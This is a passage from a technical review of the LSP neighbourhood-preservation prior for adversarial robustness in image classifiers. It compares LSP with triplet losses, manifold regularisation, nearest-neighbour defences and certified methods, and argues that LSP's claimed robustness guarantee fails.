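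TRAIN defines a neighbourhood broadly, however. It counts every image in the batch, and gives an image's nearest neighbour at most twice the weight of an image whose embedding is at right angles to that of the first. Added to TRADES on WideResNet-34-10, TRAIN raised robust accuracy from 53.40% to 54.70% and clean accuracy from 85.72% to 87.07%. Added to ECAS, another form of adversarial training, it raised robust accuracy by only 0.12 points.

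The same paper has evidence that adversarial training damages neighbourhoods, as Wei and colleagues' third premise implies. To measure how well the embedding was organised, Mi and colleagues predicted the labels of CIFAR-100 test images from their nearest neighbours in the embedding. The accuracy of these predictions fell as they gave more weight to the adversarial part of the TRADES loss. But this measure depends on labels, so it would also fall if the classes became harder to separate. It therefore cannot show that damaged neighbourhoods caused the loss of accuracy.

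Liu and colleagues found similar evidence by comparing batches of CIFAR-10 images. The more an attack changed the similarities between images in a batch, the more it usually reduced accuracy, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.49 for three training methods. Here too the causation could be reversed, because an attack that moves images into the wrong class will change their similarities to the other images.

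No independent team appears to have published a replication of LSP. These two methods come closest, but neither tests LSP's own penalty. Like LSP, they show gains, but mostly of about one point. Wei and colleagues posted their preprint on 29 March 2023, and its listing shows no later revision and no journal or conference.

### How many images the prior is worth

The fourth premise holds that preserving neighbourhoods reduces the need for data. Wei and colleagues tested this by training on parts of CIFAR-10, with and without the adversarial version of LSP. We can turn their results into numbers of images by asking how many examples plain adversarial training would need to match LSP. With 20,000 images, for instance, LSP reached 37.85%. Plain training reached 35.31% with 20,000 images and 39.17% with 30,000, so a straight line between the two gives

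$$20{,}000+10{,}000\times\frac{37.85-35.31}{39.17-35.31}\approx 26{,}600.$$

On this estimate, the prior was worth 6,600 images, or a third of the training set. The other sizes work the same way:

| Training images | Plain | With LSP | Plain training needs | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 27.26% | 35.18% | 19,800 | 2.0 |
| 20,000 | 35.31% | 37.85% | 26,600 | 1.3 |
| 30,000 | 39.17% | 42.10% | 39,700 | 1.3 |
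| 40,000 | 42.18% | 44.25% | 44,200 | 1.1 |
| 50,000 | 47.15% | 49.26% | more than 50,000 | |

The last row has no exact equivalent because the full training set has only 50,000 images. If accuracy kept rising as fast as it did between 40,000 and 50,000 images, plain training would need about 54,000, which gives a multiplier of 1.1.

The prior helped as much as doubling a small training set, but only as much as enlarging a large one by about a tenth. Random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the decline. An error of half a point in either score would change the estimates by 600 to 1,700 images, which is too little to explain the multiplier's fall from 2.0 to 1.3. The fall from 1.3 to 1.1 is less certain, because plain training gained 3.0 points between 30,000 and 40,000 images but 5.0 points between 40,000 and 50,000, whereas learning curves normally flatten. If the last gain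 had also been 3.0 points, the multiplier at 40,000 would have been about 1.2.

The results are also consistent with the prior having the same effect as a roughly fixed number of extra images. The estimates for the first four rows are 9,800, 6,600, 9,700 and 4,200 images, with no sign of the increase with training set size that would be expected if the prior multiplied the data. Either way, LSP looks most useful where data are scarce. On the full training set it adds two points, compared with the nine that a million generated images added in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

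Even the doubling at 10,000 images may overstate what the neighbour relations contribute. If the MoCo network that identifies the neighbours learned from more than those 10,000 images, LSP used unlabelled data that plain training did not. Uesato and colleagues found that unlabelled images can be nearly as useful for robustness as labelled ones, so a fair test would train MoCo on only those 10,000 images.

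A more basic problem is that the comparison includes no other regulariser. Small training sets are easy to memorise, so anything that discourages memorising might help most there. On the full training set, we can compare LSP with TRADES, which does not use neighbours. By the same extrapolation, TRADES's 48.99% is equivalent to about 3,700 extra images, compared with 4,200 for LSP. Running TRADES on 10,000 images, or LSP with randomly chosen images instead of the nearest neighbours, would show whether the doubling depends on neighbourhoods.

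## Other methods that use relations between examples

LSP preserves an image's neighbourhood even if some of the neighbours belong to another class. Triplet losses, which are older, use the labels to rearrange the neighbourhood.

### Triplet losses

Mao, Zhong and colleagues found in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that an attack moves an image's embedding towards the class that the network mistakes it for. In an ordinary network, the embeddings of attacked truck images land in the middle of the bird embeddings. Adversarial training separates some of them, but most still lie among the birds.

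Their remedy compares three images at a time: an attacked image $a'$, a randomly chosen clean image $p$ of the same class, and the nearest clean image $n$ of any other class in the current batch. The loss is

$$\max\big\{0,\ D(a',p)-D(a',n)+\alpha\big\},$$

where $D$ is the distance between two embeddings, based on the angle between them, and $\alpha$ is a margin. Suppose an attacked cat is 0.5 from another cat and 0.3 from the nearest dog, and the margin is 0.1. The loss is then 0.3, and it reaches zero only when the dog is at least 0.1 farther away than the cat. A randomly chosen dog would often be far enough away already, and the network would learn nothing from it.

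Mao and colleagues added this loss to adversarial training, along with a small penalty on the length of the embeddings. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under PGD with 20 random restarts rose from 45.2% to 50.0%, and clean accuracy fell from 87.1% to 86.2%. Logit pairing reached 46.0%. It trains the network to give an image and its attacked version similar scores, so it doesn't compare different training images. The gains were smaller on TinyImageNet, where accuracy rose from 19.3% to 20.5%, and on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, where it rose by half a point.

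The paper has no AutoAttack result because AutoAttack came out a year later. Mądry and colleagues' network, which has the same architecture, scored three points lower under AutoAttack, so the 50.0% is probably a little high too.

*Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training* (2019) measures distance by the largest difference in any coordinate and presents the loss as an addition to other defences. *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning* (2022) adds a second triplet term against invariance attacks, which change what an image shows without changing the network's output. A network that pulls too many inputs together would be easy to attack this way.

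### Manifold regularisation

Manifold regularisation starts from the assumption that natural inputs lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. A good classifier should change slowly along that surface. Nobody knows the surface, so the standard method, due to Belkin and colleagues, penalises differences between the outputs for nearby examples:

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(f(x_i)-f(x_j)\big)^2\,e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/s}.$$

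The exponential gives close pairs a large weight and distant pairs almost none. With a fixed scale $s$, this is essentially a U-statistic.

Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, tried to use this penalty on CIFAR-10 but found the data too sparse. They calculate that 50,000 images could not cover even a 16-dimensional space. By their figures for the spread of pixel values, two random images are about 20 apart in Euclidean distance, while two copies of one image, shifted by 8/255 in opposite directions at every pixel, are about 3.5 apart. If $s$ is set so that the two copies get a weight of 0.37, two random images get about $10^{-14}$. Nearest neighbours are closer than random pairs, but Jin and Rinard conclude that the original penalty yields almost no information on this dataset.

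They therefore drop all links between images. For each image $x$, they draw a random perturbation $\rho$ with every entry equal to $+8/255$ or $-8/255$, and penalise the difference between $f(x+\rho)$ and $f(x-\rho)$. A second penalty encourages the same hidden units to switch on for both perturbed copies. Like the TRADES loss, the resulting loss has one term per image.

| Network | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Verified |
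|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (PreActResNet-18) | 69.95% | 40.54% | 36.90% | |
| Small | 36.66% | 25.56% | | 21.04% |

The large network remained robust under AutoAttack, and its accuracy dropped from its PGD level by about as much as that of Mądry and colleagues' network. However, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 36.90%, about seven points below their network's 44.04%. The method's advantage is that it trains faster, because it never searches for a worst perturbation. Training took three hours on one GPU, compared with 80 hours for standard adversarial training. Neither penalty was very effective alone, with accuracy under PGD of 20% for the first and 25% for the second.

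The verified figure comes from a different network, which is small enough for a solver to certify. That network's true robust accuracy lies between 21.04% and 25.56%. Jin and Rinard's claim that 21% is the state of the art holds only among networks verified by such a solver. Their own comparison includes a network with a certified robust accuracy of 32.04% at the same perturbation size, achieved with a training method designed for certification.

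LSP gets around the sparsity of the data by taking its distances from MoCo, since raw pixels would supply very few useful relations.

### Voting by nearest neighbours

A classifier can also compare an input with its training images when it makes a prediction. Papernot and McDaniel proposed this for neural networks in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018). At each layer, the method finds the training images whose representations are closest to that of the new input (75 of them on MNIST), and it counts their labels as votes across all layers. It also computes a credibility score, which is low if the neighbours' labels disagree more than they do for ordinary images. Papernot and McDaniel hoped that adversarial examples would get low scores.

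Because a vote has no gradient, Papernot and McDaniel attacked it by moving the input's first-layer representation towards that of one training image from another class. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) repeated this attack on MNIST with perturbations of up to 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy fell only from 98.8% to 88.9%. Sitawarin and Wagner then replaced each yes-or-no vote with a smooth function of distance, and used its gradient to move the input's representations at every layer towards those of many training images of the wrong class at once. Accuracy fell to 17.4% at the same limit and to zero at 0.3. Mao and colleagues' adversarially trained baseline kept 93.9% accuracy on MNIST at 0.3.

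The credibility score did not make the method robust. A threshold of 0.1 let through 28% of the adversarial examples at 0.2, even though the attack was not designed to raise the score. The threshold also reduced clean accuracy to 91.2%, which is poor for MNIST.

A year later, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, improved the attack by updating the list of target images as the input moved and starting from several places. This time they measured the average Euclidean length of the perturbation needed to fool each classifier, on 100 MNIST images:

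| Where the classifier looks for neighbours | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (the network alone) | 1.40 | 2.83 |
| Every layer | 1.75 | 2.46 |
| Last convolutional layer | 1.52 | 2.30 |
| Several layers, compressed to 64 numbers | 1.26 | 2.40 |

Looking up neighbours made an ordinary network slightly harder to fool in two of three cases, but made the adversarially trained network easier to fool in all three. These comparisons are not exact because only the networks without lookup were tested with the CW attack. The older attack could also be misleading. It needed perturbations of length 3.32 to fool nearest-neighbour voting on raw pixels, which made that method look more robust than adversarial training, but the improved attack needed only 2.19.

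### Removing examples that lie too close together

Nearest-neighbour voting works better if examples of different classes are far apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, enforce this with adversarial pruning. Given a radius $r$, they keep the largest subset of the training set in which examples with different labels are at least $2r$ apart, and train on that subset. A standard matching algorithm finds this subset quickly when there are two classes. Finding the largest subset is computationally hard for three or more classes, but an approximate solution still separates them.

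The triangle inequality shows what the separation achieves. Suppose a test input lies within $\eta$ of a remaining example of its own class, and an adversary moves it by $t$. It is now at most $\eta+t$ from that example and at least $2r-\eta-t$ from every example of another class. The nearest neighbour therefore still has the right label as long as

$$t<r-\eta.$$

For instance, with $r=0.3$ and $\eta=0.1$, no perturbation smaller than 0.2 can succeed. The guarantee disappears once $\eta$ reaches $r$, so the training examples must be dense as well as separated. Xiong and colleagues report that robust accuracy tends to be higher when examples within a class are dense. They also report that most studies vary only one property of the data, although such properties are hard to change independently. Pruning, for example, increases the separation between classes by removing examples, which can make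 the remaining examples less dense.

Yang and colleagues evaluated pruning more rigorously than is possible for most defences. A classifier that uses a single nearest neighbour divides the input space into one cell per training example, and a solver can find the closest point to an input in any cell whose label is wrong for that input. This gives the exact size of the smallest successful perturbation, so a better attack cannot lower the result. On nine small two-class datasets, pruning increased the average size for correctly classified inputs by a factor of 1.19 to 4.69. Adding attacked examples to the training set, the equivalent of adversarial training, reduced the average on eight of the nine.

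Three of the datasets consisted of images, which Yang and colleagues first compressed to 25 numbers each. The gains on these datasets were factors of 1.19, 1.39 and 2.59. The adversary altered the 25 numbers instead of the pixels, so these results are not comparable with those at 8/255.

*When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) proves that pruning followed by nearest neighbours approaches the best achievable robust accuracy as the training set grows, for perturbations slightly smaller than $r$. The theorem gives no convergence rate, so it can't be used to work out how many examples are enough.

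They also show that using nearby examples is not enough. A histogram classifier divides the input space into boxes and takes a majority vote in each. Suppose positive examples lie between 0 and 0.25 on a line, negative ones lie between 0.5 and 1, and the classifier labels empty boxes negative. The box from 0.25 to 0.5 stays empty no matter how much data is collected, so an adversary who can move inputs by 0.1 can always push positive examples above 0.15 into it. If the classes are equally common, robust accuracy stays at 80%, although the classes are far enough apart to allow 100%. The nearest-neighbour rule has no default label and instead extends each class's label halfway across the gap.

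### Learners that see the test inputs

All these methods use relations among training examples. A transductive learner also receives the unlabelled test inputs, as a batch, before it has to label any of them. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, let an adversary who knows the learner move every test input by up to $\gamma$ first. The learner then picks any classifier from its class that meets two conditions:

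- it gives the correct label everywhere within $\gamma$ of each training example;
- its answer is constant within $\gamma$ of each altered test input, whatever that answer is.

The original test input lies within $\gamma$ of the altered one, so the classifier must give both the same label. The learner never sees the original, but it makes the same errors on the altered batch as on the original one, and ordinary learning theory can bound those errors.

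Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the class, and suppose there are $n$ training examples and $n$ test inputs. If some classifier in the class has zero robust risk at radius $2\gamma$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the share of errors on the altered batch is at most

$$\frac{d\log(2n)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For $d=10$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=5\%$, this bound is about 1.5% with logarithms to base 2. The radius doubles because the altered input may already be a distance $\gamma$ from the original, and the second condition covers a further $\gamma$ from the altered input. If no classifier is perfect, the bound becomes twice the lowest robust risk at radius $2\gamma$, plus a term of order $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$.

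For photographs, the larger radius makes the bound weak. Protection at 8/255 requires a classifier that is robust at 16/255. The best CIFAR-10 network fails on about 25% of images at 8/255 and must fail on at least as many at 16/255. If no network in the class did better, the bound would be 50% or more.

The transductive learner uses only one classifier from the class, yet it succeeds on the class with hidden errors, where every proper learner fails. If an adversary moves a test input onto a hidden point of some classifier, that classifier fails the learner's check, because its answers at the hidden point and the original input differ. Any classifier that passes the check labels the whole batch correctly.

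Without an adversary, a transductive learner can be converted into one that classifies new inputs one at a time, by filling the rest of the batch with spare training examples. This conversion fails under attack because the guarantee covers only the average error over a batch. With 10,000 inputs, it allows about 147 errors, so if the adversary alters only one input, the learner could misclassify that input every time and still meet the guarantee.

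In 2021 the transductive bound was exponentially better in $d$ than any known bound for new inputs, but majority voting has since matched it without doubling the radius. The transductive result still has the advantage of needing no vote, and Montasser and colleagues also prove it for an adversary that alters the training inputs.

### A contrastive loss from 2026

More recent work has extended the triplet idea to whole batches. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses it for dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a small synthetic one. Its contrastive loss pulls each image's embedding towards those of its attacked version and the rest of its class, and pushes it away from those of other classes. The closest images of other classes have the most influence. Across several image datasets and six attacks, robust accuracy was on average 2.8% higher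 than with earlier methods for robust distillation.

That average mixes strong and weak attacks, but only the strongest matters. The full method also uses a curriculum, training first on the images with the smallest margins under attack, so the main reported gain does not come from the contrastive loss alone.

The argument for the curriculum is weak, too. Li and colleagues reason that the smallest margin in the training set governs robust risk, but robust risk is the share of examples whose margin is zero or less. Improving the worst example's margin from $-5$ to $-4$ leaves that share unchanged. GAIRAT places a similar emphasis on examples with small margins, and its gains did not hold when it was tested with AutoAttack.

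Huang and colleagues' diffusion-guided embedding, also from 2026, does not need relations between training images, but its gain without generated images is at least as large as those of LSP and related methods.

### Nearest images against random ones

To separate the value of a relation from that of regularisation in general, one can keep the penalty and choose the partners at random. Mao and colleagues did nearly this with the triplet loss on CIFAR-10:

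| Image from another class | Clean | PGD, one start | PGD, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (adversarial training) | 87.1% | 45.7% | 45.2% |
| Random | 81.0% | 49.9% | 45.6% |
| Nearest in the batch | 86.2% | 51.6% | 50.0% |

Under PGD with 20 starts, random images provide only 0.3 of the 4.8 points gained, so almost the whole gain depends on choosing a nearby image. With one start, random images appear to provide 4.2 of 5.9 points, which would suggest that most of the benefit is ordinary regularisation. The 20-start measurement is better because a single start overestimates the robustness of the random version, which loses 4.4 points when the restarts are added, far more than either of the other versions.

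This is the best evidence here that relations between examples have an effect of their own, but it comes from single training runs evaluated without AutoAttack. Testing with AutoAttack might shrink the gain or change the ranking again. These relations also use labels, whereas LSP's do not. Using nearer examples does not always help, either. When Mao and colleagues varied the number of candidates from 250 to 2,000, accuracy under PGD with one start stayed between 50.2% and 51.2%, and was lowest with the most candidates.

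LSP and the two similar methods from 2023 keep their gains of about one or two points under AutoAttack, but none of the three was compared with a version that used random partners. Attacks designed for a particular defence have so far been tried mainly on the nearest-neighbour methods, and they removed most of the apparent robustness of deep k-nearest neighbours. Pruning withstands even an exact attack, but only on data with few dimensions, where distances between raw inputs are much more informative than for photographs.

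## What a certificate for such a prior must prove

Wei and colleagues' last premise is that the robustness gained from LSP can come with a guarantee. They support it by citing a theorem about classifiers whose scores change slowly. The theorem is correct and takes a few lines to prove. The weak step is the earlier claim that LSP makes the scores change slowly.

### The margin theorem

Let $f_c(x)$ be the score for class $c$. Let $a$ be the class with the highest score at $x$, and $m$ its lead over the runner-up. Suppose that within distance $r$ of $x$, no score changes by more than $L$ times the distance moved. Then no perturbation $\delta$ shorter than both $r$ and $m/(2L)$ changes the prediction. Each score moves by less than $m/2$, so for every other class $c$

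$$f_a(x+\delta)>f_a(x)-\frac m2\ \ge\ f_c(x)+\frac m2>f_c(x+\delta).$$

With two classes and a single score whose sign is the prediction, the safe radius is $|f(x)|/L$.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives a sharper version for Euclidean distance, with $\sqrt2$ in place of 2. If the top score falls by $t$ and the runner-up rises by $t$, the list of scores as a whole moves by $\sqrt2\,t$, which is more than either score moves alone, and $L$ limits the movement of the whole list. For a lead of 0.6 and $L = 3$, the safe radius grows from 0.10 to 0.14.

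The theorem guarantees that a prediction is stable but not that it is correct, so the usual score is certified accuracy, the share of test examples that the classifier gets right and for which the safe radius is at least $\epsilon$. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

### Between the training examples

The bound $L$ has to hold at every point the adversary can reach. LSP compares training examples only with one another, and a function can satisfy the bound at all of them but violate it in between.

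Put the examples on a line at …, −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3, …, and label each with its sign. The score $f(x)=x$ would classify them well, and the two examples nearest zero would tolerate any perturbation below 0.1. Now take

$$f(x)=x+0.1\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi(x-0.1)}{0.2}\right).$$

The sine is zero at every example, so $f(x)=x$ there. Thus $f$ labels every example correctly and preserves all distances between examples, so the LSP penalty is zero for any number of neighbours. But $f(0.07)=0.07-0.081=-0.011$, so moving the example at 0.1 by 0.03 flips its label.

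The slope of this function at the examples is $1+\pi\approx4.14$. With $L$ set to this value, the theorem gives a safe radius of 0.024, just under the true value of 0.026. Estimating $L$ from the distances between examples would give 1 and certify a radius of 0.1, which is too large. A taller wave can make the slope arbitrarily large while the penalty stays at zero.

Trained networks may not oscillate like this, but then the guarantee comes from gradient descent's bias towards smooth functions, and that bias needs a proof. Vardi and colleagues proved nearly the opposite for some two-layer networks.

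One experiment comes close to testing this gap. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) took an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 42.5% robust accuracy at 8/255 and trained a second network to reproduce its class probabilities. Copying them only on the clean training images transferred almost none of the robustness. The second network's robust accuracy was 0.5%, although its clean accuracy was slightly higher than the original's. When it was instead trained to give the original's clean answers on attacked images, its robust accuracy reached 41.6%.

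The adversarial version of LSP checks attacked copies, and it could detect the point 0.07 in the example above. But it covers only the perturbations that PGD finds around training images.

### How dense the examples would have to be

Wei and colleagues address the space between examples by considering an idealised limit in which training examples lie so densely around $x$ that preserving distances between neighbours amounts to controlling $L_x$.

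In the example, neighbours are 0.2 apart and the adversary moves an input by 0.03. On a line, reducing the spacing to 0.03 takes about seven times as many examples. If the data vary in $k$ directions, it takes $(0.2/0.03)^k$ times as many. For $k=20$ that is about $3\times10^{16}$, so CIFAR-10 would need $1.5\times10^{21}$ training images instead of 50,000. This argument for the prior therefore requires far more data than anyone could collect, even though the prior was meant to reduce the need for data.

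Density alone isn't enough either, because a wave with a period of 0.03 would pass between the new examples just as the old one did. A valid argument needs some limit on the function from another source. Suppose we already know a crude Lipschitz constant $K$, every point within the adversary's reach lies within $s$ of some training example, and the embedding multiplies all distances between examples by the same factor $c$. For a training example $x$ and a perturbed version $x'$, going by way of the example nearest to $x'$ gives

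$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le c\,\big(\|x-x'\|+s\big)+Ks.$$

LSP could help with the first term. But if $K$ is 100 and the lead is 0.6, the last term alone uses up the allowance of 0.3 once $s$ reaches 0.003.

Photographs pose a further difficulty because the adversary does not have to stay among natural images. Let inputs have two coordinates, let every natural input have $x_2=0$, and let $f(x)=x_1+100x_2$. The LSP penalty is zero however many natural inputs we collect, because none of them vary in $x_2$, the direction in which $f$ is steep. Yet lowering $x_2$ by 0.0011 flips the label of the input $(0.1,\,0)$.

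Wei and colleagues see some support for the density argument in an experiment without adversarial training, where accuracy under PGD rose from 12.9% with two neighbours per image to 28.0% with eight and 30.1% with 32. I don't think this experiment tests the argument, which requires closer neighbours, because using more neighbours from the same training set brings in images that are farther away. Varying the size of the training set would be a better test, but in 20 dimensions even going from 10,000 to 50,000 images shortens the typical spacing by only about 8%.

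### The overall scale

Because LSP compares only proportions, multiplying every embedding by 1,000 multiplies $L$ by 1,000 at no cost, so a low penalty cannot bound $L$.

A good reply is that LSP acts on the logits, the scores before the network turns them into probabilities, and multiplying the logits by 1,000 also multiplies the lead by 1,000. The safe radius depends only on the ratio of lead to slope, which stays the same. The difficulty then comes partly from Wei and colleagues stating the theorem in terms of probabilities, because a lead in probability can never exceed 1, while the slope can keep growing. Take two classes whose logits differ by $cx$, and an input at $x=0.1$. The true safe radius is 0.1 for every positive $c$, and the theorem gives exactly this value when we apply it to the logits. Applied to the probabilities, it gives 0.1 for $c=1$ but only 0.02 for $c=100$ and 0.002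 for $c=1{,}000$.

Switching to logits repairs the theorem but not the argument for LSP, because LSP doesn't control the ratio either. Suppose the positive examples lie at 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the negative ones at −1.0, −1.1 and −1.2, and each example has two neighbours. The score $f(x)=x$ tolerates perturbations up to 1. Now let the score equal $x$ up to $x=-1$, stay at −1 until $x=0.98$, and equal $100x-99$ from there on. The positive examples get scores of 1, 11 and 21. The distances between these scores are 100 times larger than before but in the same proportions, so the penalty is still zero. But the score now reaches zero at $x=0.99$, so the example at 1.0 tolerates a perturbation of only 0.01, because its lead is unchanged while its slope is 100 times steeper.

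Real networks can have this fault. Brau and colleagues plot the lead of an ordinary ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image, and it falls from 10.2 to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of 0.24 at the same image.

### Distances the adversary does not use

Without adversarial training, LSP takes its distances from MoCo. Write $g$ for MoCo's embedding, and suppose LSP succeeds completely, so that $f$ stretches MoCo's distances by at most a factor $c$ everywhere, attacked images included. In pixels we then have

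$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le c\,\|g(x)-g(x')\|\le c\,L_g\,\|x-x'\|,$$

where $L_g$ is MoCo's own Lipschitz constant. Nobody has bounded it, and MoCo's training includes no adversarial perturbations. With a lead of 0.6 and $c=1$, the safe radius is 0.3 in MoCo's distance. If $L_g$ is 100, it is 0.003 in pixels. A classifier that copied MoCo's geometry perfectly would also copy its adversarial examples.

The adversarial version replaces MoCo with the network's own embedding of clean images. Wei and colleagues report that by the end of training, over 90% of an image's neighbours in this embedding share its label. This is decent evidence that the neighbourhoods are meaningful for clean images, but it does not bound how far a small pixel change can move an image there.

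### What a sufficient theorem would state

A theorem supporting the claim for LSP would have roughly this form: if the data satisfy assumption $A$, then training on $n$ examples returns, with high probability, a network with robust risk at most $\beta$. To be useful, the theorem would have to meet four conditions.

- **A testable assumption.** Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound for Gaussian data applies to every learner, so $A$ has to exclude such distributions. A developer must be able to check $A$ on the data at hand. If the check takes more examples than the prior saves, nothing is gained.
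- **Control inside the whole perturbation set.** The bound has to cover every point the adversary can reach, in the distance the adversary uses, and it has to concern the lead relative to the slope.
- **A sample bound below that of robust ERM.** Robust ERM must provably need more than $n$ examples under the same assumption. Otherwise $A$ may simply have made the problem easy for everyone.
- **Validity for the trained network.** The theorem has to apply to the weights that training produces, not to an ideal minimiser of the loss.

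Meeting all four conditions is possible. The rounding classifier for binary data in Schmidt and colleagues' Bernoulli model comes very close, though it doesn't use relations between examples.

A developer can also meet the last condition after training. If there is a way to certify single inputs, certified accuracy on $N$ fresh examples bounds the robust risk of that particular network. With 95% confidence the risk is at most

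$$1-\text{certified accuracy}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2N}},$$

and the last term is 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 examples. This requires no assumption about the data beyond i.i.d. sampling, and no theory of training.

### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

Two families of methods already certify trained networks in this way. One builds the Lipschitz constant into the architecture. If a network applies its layers in turn, its constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. For an ordinary network this product is usually far too large to be useful; eighteen layers with a constant of 2 each would give 262,144. If every layer has a constant of 1, the network's constant is at most 1, and the certificate takes a single forward pass to compute the scores. It is the highest score's lead over the second highest, divided by $\sqrt2$.

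For a linear layer, the Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. Designers often use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates such matrices while keeping them orthogonal. It passes information between neighbouring positions in the image by shifting features, which also preserves length. Training still has to produce large leads of the top class score over the runner-up, because a network with a constant of 1 and tiny leads has valid certificates with radii close to zero.

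*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) uses the other approach, randomised smoothing. These are recent CIFAR-10 results from both families, and one from a third method that tracks intervals. Euclidean radii are measured with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Method | Perturbation limit | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
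|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, original images only | 0.14, Euclidean | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| Larger LipNeXt, with generated images | 0.14, Euclidean | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| The same network | 0.42, Euclidean | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.5, Euclidean | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| Randomised smoothing | 1.0, Euclidean | 75.2% | 46.6% |
| AD-CERT (intervals) | 2/255 per pixel | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| AD-CERT (intervals) | 8/255 per pixel | 53.7% | 35.8% |
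| SortNet (Lipschitz constant of 1) | 8/255 per pixel | 54.8% | 40.4% |

The Euclidean rows look much better than the last two partly because their adversary is weaker. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.74, four times the largest radius in the LipNeXt rows. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) notes that a Euclidean guarantee can be converted into a per-pixel one through inequalities between the two norms. For a per-pixel change of 2/255, the required Euclidean radius is 0.435. The larger LipNeXt network certifies at most 55.8% at that radius, compared with 65.1% for AD-CERT at 2/255.

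AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, trains with interval bounds, which are lower and upper limits computed for every unit in the network from the allowed range of each pixel. If the lower limit for the correct class is above the upper limits for all others, no allowed perturbation can cause a misclassification. Training minimises a loss based on these limits and also teaches the network to match, on attacked images, a robust teacher's outputs on the clean versions. At 8/255, the finished network classifies 36.7% of images correctly under AutoAttack, and a separate verifier certifies 35.8%, so we know its true robust accuracy to within a point. The teacher scored 42.0% under AutoAttack, but the verifier certified none of the ten images that Melis and colleagues tested, with 1,000 seconds for each, so a network can be robust even when a verifier cannot prove it.

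Requiring a proof lowers robust accuracy considerably. At 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the table is 40.4%, while the most robust network on RobustBench has 75.3% under AutoAttack. Still, AD-CERT is much more robust than LSP without adversarial training. At 2/255, AD-CERT has an accuracy of at least 65.1% and LSP at most 15.1%, though AD-CERT's clean accuracy is 15 points lower.

The published figures for interval training are probably somewhat high. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report that researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test set. When Kaulen et al. tuned on separate validation images instead, the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy got worse in every case. Tuning on the test set also invalidates the 1.2-point margin above, which assumes fresh examples. Kaulen et al.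 also found that progress at 8/255 has stalled and that the oldest interval method is still competitive.

Errors in computing a certificate, including rounding errors, can also make it invalid. Certifiers often estimate a layer's largest stretch with an iteration that approaches the true value from below, so stopping early understates $L$ and overstates the safe radius. Brau and colleagues describe a certifier with flawed code that certified a model as robust on 98.4% of MNIST test images at a radius where attacks succeeded on nearly all of them. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that even exact calculation by the certifier isn't enough, because the network itself runs in rounded arithmetic. An adversary who controls the weights can exploit this to obtain false certificates for ordinary test images. Murray addresses the problem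 by bounding the rounding error separately over the whole perturbation set.

None of this reduces the need for data. Generated images raised LipNeXt's certified accuracy from 73.2% to 79.2% at radius 0.14, and from 43.3% to 54.9% at radius 0.42, with the architecture fixed at 256 million weights. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about five points.

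### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify any classifier, including one whose Lipschitz constant is enormous or unknown. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be the probabilities of the two most common answers. By a 2019 theorem of Cohen and colleagues, no perturbation of Euclidean length below

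$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_a)-\Phi^{-1}(p_b)\big)$$

changes the returned answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_a=0.9$ and $p_b=0.1$, the radius is 0.64.

This is another case of the margin theorem. Brau and colleagues explain that $\Phi^{-1}$ of a class's probability, as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$ for any underlying classifier. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary. Moving the input by $t$ straight towards that boundary lowers $\Phi^{-1}(p_a)$ by exactly $t/\sigma$, and no other classifier with the same $p_a$ allows a larger drop.

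Consider smoothing the earlier oscillating score, whose LSP penalty was zero. With $\sigma=0.1$, the example at 0.1 gets a positive vote 72% of the time, which gives a certified radius of 0.059. The unsmoothed classifier failed at a perturbation of 0.026. The smoothed classifier changes its answer only at zero, so its actual tolerance for this example is 0.1. Smoothing averages over the neighbourhood of an input, so it accounts for oscillations between training examples that the LSP penalty missed by comparing only the examples themselves.

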